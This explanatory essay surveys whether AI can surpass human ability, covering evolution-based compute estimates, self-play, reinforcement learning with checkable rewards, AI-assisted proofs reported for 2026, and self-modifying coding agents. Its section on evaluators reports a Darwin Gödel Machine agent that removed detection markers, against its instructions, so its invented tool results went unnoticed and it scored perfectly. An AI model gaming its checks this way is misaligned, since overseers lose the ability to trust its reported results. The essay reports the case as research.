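| Raw computation, if spending stays constant | 1.5× | about 81 |

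None of these is a forecast. Fourfold growth depends mostly on spending, which Genewein and colleagues estimate grows 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, spending would be about 3.5 billion times as high after 24 years. If a training run costs $100 million today, its counterpart then would cost thousands of times the world's current annual output.

The 14-year figure avoids some of this problem but adds another, because it depends on the assumption that better ways to train language models would also reduce the compute needed to repeat evolution. At a threefold improvement a year, algorithms alone would cut that compute about five-million-fold in 14 years. Cotra allowed for a cut of only about 100,000-fold in the evolution anchor by 2100.

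The target could be too low or too high. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, reliably repeating its evolution might take a million times as much computation. But engineers may need only a tiny fraction of the target. At 10²⁵ operations a second, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations corresponds to 50 seconds of evolution. If AI had to repeat evolution step by step, today's models would be no more capable than the first animals with neurons.

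### Where engineering differs from evolution

Today's models can do so much with so little computation partly because they learn from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved. Engineering also differs from evolution in other ways, not all of which make the engineers' task easier.

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and greater intelligence often doesn't help enough to make up for the extra food it requires and the slower growth. Engineers can select directly for the abilities they want, which makes human-level intelligence look easier to reach. The tradeoff also suggests that human intelligence stopped increasing when more of it no longer helped people leave more offspring, and that point need not be near the limit of what is possible. But while natural selection acts on survival itself, engineers rely on tests, which a system can pass without having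 the ability they are meant to measure.

Evolution also had a ready-made environment. Simulating the physical world in enough detail to reproduce it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Robots could use the real world instead, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important parts of evolution with them might take millions of years. They think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. For many abilities, human text has turned out to be an easily obtained substitute for such an environment. It is less useful for developing abilities far beyond those of people, because it contains no examples of them.

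Biology limits human brains in ways that don't apply to computers. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a person has only a few decades to learn. A commenter on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that brains can't easily get more experience, because that would take a longer life or faster neurons. Developers can give a model much more data, so a network much smaller than a brain might match people.

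These limits are the best biological evidence that intelligence above the human level is possible, since engineers can remove all of them. They don't show how much removing them would increase intelligence. Elephants and sperm whales, for example, have much larger brains than people but lack our scientific ability.

Much of what people can do also comes from culture. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but no writing or mathematics. An engineer relies on thousands of years of other people's discoveries, so the step from ape to human may have been smaller than the difference between an ape and an engineer suggests. This makes human-level AI look easier, since a machine can read what people took millennia to work out.

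A machine can skip most of the work that produced human culture, but only while it is catching up with people. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each brain performed 10²⁴ operations, the total is 10³⁵, which is only a millionth of the evolution estimate but 200 million times as much as the training run above. Once a machine has caught up, it may work much more efficiently than people did, but evolution provides no example of a mind that has gone further.

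## Whether learning can carry a system past its teachers

A model trained on everything people have written has no further human examples to copy. Large language models are first trained to predict human text, and their error is lowest when their probabilities match what people write. If 30% of writers get some fact wrong, the model with the lowest error also gives the wrong version 30% of the time. Imitation alone therefore seems to produce a model with broad knowledge that is only as reliable as its average source.

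Training a model to predict human text may not limit it to the skill of the people who wrote the text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The training task therefore still rewards improvement after a model has reached the writers' level, though nothing guarantees that training will produce it.

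### More than any single teacher

A model can combine facts that no single person has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a link between two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One showed that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other showed that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without running an experiment, and a small trial later supported the idea for some patients. A language model may have been trained on both groups of papers and thousands of other such pairs. But it still has to make the connection, and someone has to test whether the treatment works.

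Imperfect teachers' mistakes can also cancel out. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 98% of the time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in chess. They trained models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, then made each model always play the move it rated most probable, which works like a vote among the players it had learned from. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass those players, apparently because their games were less varied.

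Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not the ones people share. If each of the 101 people is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voting also can't select a brilliant move that hardly any teacher plays.

### Self-play

In self-play, a program produces its own examples by playing against itself, so it can find moves that no person has played. AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky used as an example against Chollet, learned Go this way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, gave it the rules and a network with random weights. It then repeated these steps:

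1. In each position, the network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the final result.
2. A search guided by these numbers simulates 1,600 continuations and produces better move probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses a move according to π and plays on to the end, where the rules give the result z: 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves p closer to π and v closer to z.

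Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the error that training reduces is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are better than the network's first impressions, so the network always has a slightly better player to copy. As the network improves, the search starts from better estimates and improves on them again.

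After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games by human experts. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day.

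A year later, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with nearly the same procedure. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Board games suit self-play unusually well, partly because exact rules let a program play millions of games and know who won each one. In games with two players and one winner, the opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so it is never far too strong or too weak to teach anything. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried self-play on Diplomacy, a game of shifting alliances. Their program became superhuman in a two-player version. In the full seven-player game, it settled on a strategy that didn't work with players who had learned from people.

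Self-play can also leave blind spots, because a program mostly sees positions it would reach itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games by steering it into positions it badly misjudged. Human amateurs could beat that opponent easily.

### Rewards that a computer can check

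Developers can use a similar idea with language models wherever a computer can check an answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, then receives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The check might compare a number with the known solution, run tests on code or verify a formal proof. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find methods no one taught it.

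The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple version for its model R1-Zero in 2025. The model writes several answers to each question, and an answer i with reward rᵢ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. In DeepSeek's first report, R1-Zero's success rate on the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. This stage of training used no human examples of reasoning.

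If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. The model has to produce a right answer by chance before training can reinforce it. The method might therefore add no new abilities, and only bring out what the model could already do occasionally.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, and allowed each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

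$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two test problems 10% of the time before training. After training, it solves one 80% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in most of their comparisons. On a programming test, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on one attempt from 23.8% to 28.1%, but with 128 attempts the original model solved about 50% of the problems and the trained one 42.8%. In one comparison on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the trained model solved no problem that the original didn't. Both solved 19 at least once, only the original solved another 4, and neither solved the remaining 7. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend what it could solve.

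One objection is that a model given many attempts may guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found valid solutions, so luck doesn't explain everything. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the AIME at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024. But another language model judged the reasoning, and it could have favoured the trained model's tidier style.

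Others found new abilities after longer or better-designed training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the original never solved in any number of attempts, but it learned to solve few new problems in areas where the original was already strong. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a set of operations on strings of letters, taught a model each one separately, and then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model could then handle longer chains that it had never practised. When they instead trained it on worked examples of the same problems, it didn't learn to do this.

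The findings are compatible, because short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes a model more reliable, while longer training, or training on combinations, can add new abilities. None of these experiments used a model close to the largest of its time, so they give little evidence of how much the best models have gained.

The distinction between reliability and ability also matters less for long tasks, because more reliable steps can make such a task possible for the first time. In a task with 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes without an error in 0.5% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes without an error in 95%. When a checker can pick out the one correct answer among a thousand, a rare success is enough to make a discovery, but without a checker, someone has to trust the first answer.

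### Training on a model's own output

Without an outside check, a model that learns from its own output tends to deteriorate, as in Zenil's result. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on the previous version's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare material disappears first, because a limited sample often misses it and the next model then can't learn it. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the decline was slight.

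Developers can also prevent collapse by adding new output to the old data instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect for a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* If E₁ is the first model's error, replacing the data gives an error of n × E₁ after n rounds. Keeping all the data gives

$$E_n = E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E_1$$

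After ten rounds, the error is ten times as large in one case and 1.55 times as large in the other. Even in the better case, the model never improves on its first version without an outside signal.

Chen and colleagues report that models that reward themselves often learn to exploit their own judge. Even with outside checks, training only on accepted answers can make a model's answers less varied, much as Yue's trained models lost the ability to find some solutions.

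### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want systems to get these signals from the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can't produce superhuman ability across many subjects and that useful human data is running out. They expect future systems to learn over months or years, act through software and machines as well as in conversation, receive rewards based on the results of their actions, and plan in ways people never taught them.

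Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on a person's opinion of an answer that nobody has tried, because a system trained this way can't learn to prefer answers whose merits the person doesn't recognise. They accept feedback from people who have tried the result, such as someone reporting how a cake tasted. A health assistant could also learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and an AI tutor from exam results. They cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as a success. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

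The example supports them only in part, because a proof checker gives its result at once and is almost never wrong. Data on sleep and exam results arrive slowly, depend on many other things and measure only part of what people want. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay, and expect drug trials and other real-world experiments to naturally slow AI self-improvement.

### Benchmarks in 2026

Scores on difficult tests with checkable answers have risen quickly. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the research-level mathematics problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two figures come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected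 many faulty problems in June 2026 and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and people can solve all of the games. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Only the 62.7% can be fairly compared with the scores of other companies' models, but the 99.9% is better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do with suitable software.

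These scores could not come from copying a human solution to the same game, so they are evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat their training data. But the games have definite goals, and a player can immediately see what an action does.

### AI-written proofs and who has checked them

Unsolved problems are a better test because no answer exists to copy, but claimed solutions still need careful checking. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about.

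The claims of 2026 are much stronger, partly because many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that several groups have written separate kernels, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Reviewers also look for the word "sorry", which can take the place of a missing step in an unfinished proof. They also have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the famous problem, not an easier one with a similar name.

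The main results have reached different stages of verification:

- **Unit distance conjecture.** OpenAI announced in May that a language model had settled this question of Erdős's about points in the plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.
- **Navier–Stokes with an outside force.** In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations for moving fluids can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote its results fully in Lean. In November, mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not finished vetting it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.
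- **Navier–Stokes without a force.** Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on this stronger result on 20 November. At the time of Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, they had yet to release a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.
- **Exponential Time Hypothesis.** OpenAI and Anthropic have both produced refutations of this widely used assumption about hard computing problems. Genewein and colleagues call them candidates.
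- **Quasi-Riemann hypothesis.** This came in a large batch of results that OpenAI published in October. Two people outside OpenAI have since written Lean proofs of one version, according to *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026).

That batch also shows why the wording of a theorem matters. One group of its results concerned the Calderón problem, which asks whether measurements on an object's surface determine how it conducts electricity inside. OpenAI published a Lean proof for this group that covers a case where the answer is no, but it leaves out the separate theorem about a case where the answer is yes.

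### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part exactly 1/2. These zeros control how evenly prime numbers are spread. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) records OpenAI's result, which ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier that year, Claude had proved that more than two-thirds of the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, a result that *Proof Perplexity* (2026) analyses.

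On 20 November, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with an unreleased version of Claude, and said the code proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day, the two organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They ran several independent checkers. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge and Claude hadn't written it themselves.

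Five days after the release, Anthropic researchers published a version with about 76,000 lines. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all of its code. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran their own checks and found no errors. Both versions also prove a generalised hypothesis, but the certificate of 21 November covers only the original.

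The proof is now very unlikely to be wrong. But as of early December, no mathematician had read and understood all of it, and no journal had published it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication and two years of scrutiny. Its president told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize for work done with AI, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Some reports still give the length of the written proof as 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge has since called a joke.

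Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge decided to look for a chain of mathematical transformations to replace this technique, and tested the idea in a simplified case. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied many of the crucial steps, some of which Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

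The proof goes far beyond imitation, but mathematicians don't yet know whether it contains new concepts. In March 2026 Terence Tao expected a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof mostly combined familiar ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says that the new proof seems to use completely different ingredients, while his colleague James Maynard thinks it's too early to tell. Rubinstein's outline, as summarised in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, connects prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians already knew well. So an abstraction barrier may still exist, but if it does, AI can achieve far more without crossing it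 than most people expected. Weeks before the proof, Tao had suggested 2050 as a possible date.

### From proofs to judgement

Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. thezvi quotes his comparison with a company that has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Understanding AI, however, takes seriously the possibility that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

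Experiments on smaller models give some support to both. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little elsewhere. When they trained one model on mathematics problems alone, reinforcement learning also improved its results in other subjects, while training on worked solutions often made them worse. This is evidence for some transfer, but many of the other subjects also had answers that a program could mark, so the study provides little evidence about judgement.

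Learning is also harder when experiments are slow. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of 4.9 million games in three days. A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day would need more than 13 years to produce as many results. A system that starts with human knowledge should need far fewer. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only where people already understand the process well enough to simulate it.

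Strategy combines these problems. A company may wait years to learn whether a decision was good, can't go back and try another choice, and faces competitors who react to what it does. Developers can have experts write marking schemes and another model apply them, but the system then learns to satisfy the scheme. Someone also has to choose what to try, as Alpöge did when he picked an analogy to pursue.

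More tasks are also becoming checkable. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude took eleven days to complete a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began in 2024. Being able to check results helps in mathematics and some kinds of software, where people can state exactly what they want, but it helps much less with a question such as which disease a laboratory should study next.

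Researchers could test transfer directly by taking two copies of a strong model, giving one a long course of reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming only, and asking both to forecast events that haven't happened yet. If the trained copy's forecasts proved clearly better a year later, the training would have improved its answers to questions that nobody could check during training. For slow experiments, researchers could give an AI system and several expert teams the same laboratory budget, enough for perhaps a hundred trials, and compare what they discovered. If the AI did much better, that would show it could choose good experiments and not only analyse many cheap ones.

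The Riemann proof will also provide evidence. If mathematicians find a new theory in it and use that theory to solve other problems, a system will have produced the kind of concept that people once had to supply. Repeated success on problems and approaches that the AI chose for itself would be stronger evidence. If the proof instead combines known tools on a scale that no person could manage, and later systems still need someone like Alpöge to choose the direction, the case for a limit on judgement will be stronger.

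## What evolutionary search by computer has found

Self-play and rewards improve a model by changing its weights, while evolutionary search can improve a program without changing the weights, so its results are code that people can read, test and reuse. It has produced new mathematics and small but measurable savings in AI training, and a few systems have used it to rewrite their own code.

### How the search works

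In AlphaEvolve, a language model edits programs from a database, and an evaluator selects which results to keep (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user marks the parts of the first program that may change, which can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. In each round, the system picks one program as the parent and several others as inspiration, and shows the language model their code and scores. The evaluator runs the edited program on easy tests first, and only programs that do well go on to harder, slower tests.

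AlphaEvolve's database combines two older techniques to keep its programs varied. One divides the programs into "islands", populations that evolve separately. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program doesn't have to beat a long one to survive. A program that scores poorly can therefore have descendants that score very well.

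Older systems changed programs at random, or by rules that experts wrote by hand. Most random changes break a program, while a language model has seen enough code to propose edits that at least make sense. If a fraction p of the proposed edits improves the program, then k improvements take on average

$$\frac{k}{p} \text{ trials}$$

One of AlphaEvolve's best results took 15 successive changes. The table shows how long 15 improvements would take with three invented values of p.

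| Share of edits that help | Trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 million | almost 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | about 10 days |
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 25 hours |

FunSearch used millions of proposals from a small language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands from stronger models, though its prompts also contain much more information. But a language model's knowledge could hold a search back if the model keeps proposing variations on what people have already published.

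### From architecture search to FunSearch

In the late 2010s, many researchers used automated search to design neural networks, an approach called neural architecture search. In one early project at Google, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained 12,800 candidate networks to find a good one. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search, which makes no use of earlier trials, did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard tests. Experts had already limited the options to designs made of good parts, so almost any candidate worked fairly well, and those experts deserve much of the credit for the results.

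AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, removed most of that help. It built learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and even for a trivial task, as few as one program in 10¹² worked well. Random search did badly, but evolution rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method of training them. This is good evidence that selection can find good designs even when they are rare, though people had known these designs for decades.

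FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, added a language model to evolutionary search and set a new record on the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496. But it could change only one short function, and each candidate had to run within about 20 minutes on one processor.

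### AlphaEvolve's mathematical results

AlphaEvolve can change whole files of code and spend hours on each test. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, most of them open. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the results it matched are probably impossible to improve.

Some of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians knew how to place 592 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, and AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593. It also lowered an upper limit in one of Erdős's problems from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

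For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer, rather than looking for the answer directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs made large gains from a crude start, and later ones specialised in small corrections.

The best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Neural networks spend much of their computation on this. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but nobody can apply them repeatedly to larger matrices. With AlphaEvolve's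 method, the saving compounds. Two 1,024×1,024 matrices take five levels of 4×4 blocks, so compared with Strassen's method the number of multiplications falls to

$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^5 \approx 90\%$$

This doesn't make a computer 10% faster, because additions and moving data also take time. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all, by one to three multiplications each, but couldn't improve it for 3×3 or 5×5 matrices.

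### Savings at Google

Google's data centres have to assign each computing job to a machine. If a job takes nearly all of a machine's memory, the processors left over become useless to other jobs. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring machines:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

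Other considerations aside, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −2.4 if the job needs 20% of its processing power and 20% of its memory. It scores about −9.0 if the job needs 10% of the processing power and 80% of the memory, because the job would leave the machine badly unbalanced.

The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve developed it in a simulator, and Novikov and colleagues then tested it on workloads that the search hadn't used. Measurements after Google adopted the rule confirmed the result, so the simulator was a good enough evaluator.

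AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's language model Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken only about 5% of the training time to begin with, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of a language model's code by 32% and simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, although the usual design software found the same simplification independently.

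AlphaEvolve used versions of Gemini as its language models, so Gemini helped to speed up its own training. A saving of 1% is small for the field. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1% about every three days. But Genewein and colleagues attribute most of that yearly progress to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. About 110 savings of 1% would triple efficiency, so a machine that finds small improvements could matter a great deal if it keeps finding them and they can be combined.

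Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve cut the engineering work on such an operation from several months to days. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the time without AlphaEvolve as weeks, not months, so the saving in labour is less certain than the saving in computation. All these figures come from Google, and Google Cloud uses some of them to promote AlphaEvolve to businesses.

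Others have since reproduced part of the mathematical work. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. The system gets strong results with freely available language models, so the method doesn't depend on Google's models.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

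The search started with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent from the archive of those kept so far received a suggested change based on its own failures and made that change to its own code, producing a new agent. The new agent then took a programming test and joined the archive if it could still edit code, which about half of the new agents could.

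An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score α and on how many working offspring n it already has. It is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+n} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}}$$

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.1. One that solves 20% and has no offspring gets about 0.05, so the system still picks it about half as often as the better agent.

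The experiment used two tests. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The table gives the best scores after 80 rounds, on the subsets of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
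| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, so that no improvement could help produce the next one, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The full method gained 30 points, so at most 11 of them came from agents getting better at improving agents. The full run also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-improvement.

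The scores in the table are probably a little too high, because the search used the same tasks to select the best agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent scored 14.2%.

Most of the improvements were practical. For example, agents learned to replace a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Human engineers had already reached about the same level. The best verified open-source agent, which used the same language model, scored 51% on the same SWE-bench tasks.

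Some of the gains carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the agent evolved for Polyglot had been developed for OpenAI's o3-mini, and with two Claude models it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point.

The language models' weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout the run. The agents could make better use of a model but couldn't make the model itself more capable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could also rewrite the code that trains the models, which would cost far more.

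### Newer self-modifying agents

The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects parents partly by how well their descendants do, because an agent can score well and still produce poor offspring. For example, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks but has descendants averaging 45% may be a worse parent than one that solves 40% and has descendants averaging 55%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes both this system and Live-SWE-Agent, which doesn't need a long search beforehand because it builds and changes its own tools while it works on a problem.

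Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the changes, which people designed and fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this has brought gains in more than one field. Hyperagents come closer to the loop Good imagined, but an agent that improves its method of searching still needs a test of whether the new method is better.

### What the evaluator misses

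In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never used. The software put special markers in the log whenever an agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted that as an invention. One agent removed the markers, although its instructions had told it to leave them alone, and got a perfect score after only two changes. The inventions continued, but the evaluator could no longer detect them. Another agent made real progress on the problem but got a lower score.

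The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. They caught this case by reading the changes, which gets harder as the changes become longer and more numerous. A search that tries thousands of programs also has many chances to find any weakness in the test.

An evolutionary search also needs a good evaluator, and writing one can be most of the work. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve's users could set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. People often realize that they left out a requirement only after they see a bad solution get a high score.

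Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define, such as simplicity, but the model is easier to fool than a mathematical check. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the research they surveyed improves systems against a fixed outside standard. Few systems change their own standard, and nothing obvious prevents those systems from making it easier to meet.

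### When the gains flatten

Any one problem has a best possible answer, so a search for it must eventually stop improving. Progress usually slows long before that. Suppose that one proposed edit in 100 helps at first, and that this share halves after each improvement. The first k improvements then take

$$100 \times (2^k - 1) \text{ trials}$$

The first ten improvements take about 100,000 trials, and the next ten take more than 100 million. A language model ten times better at proposing edits would add only about three improvements for the same number of trials. But if the share of helpful edits falls by only a tenth after each improvement, the first ten take about 1,700 trials and the next ten about 4,800.

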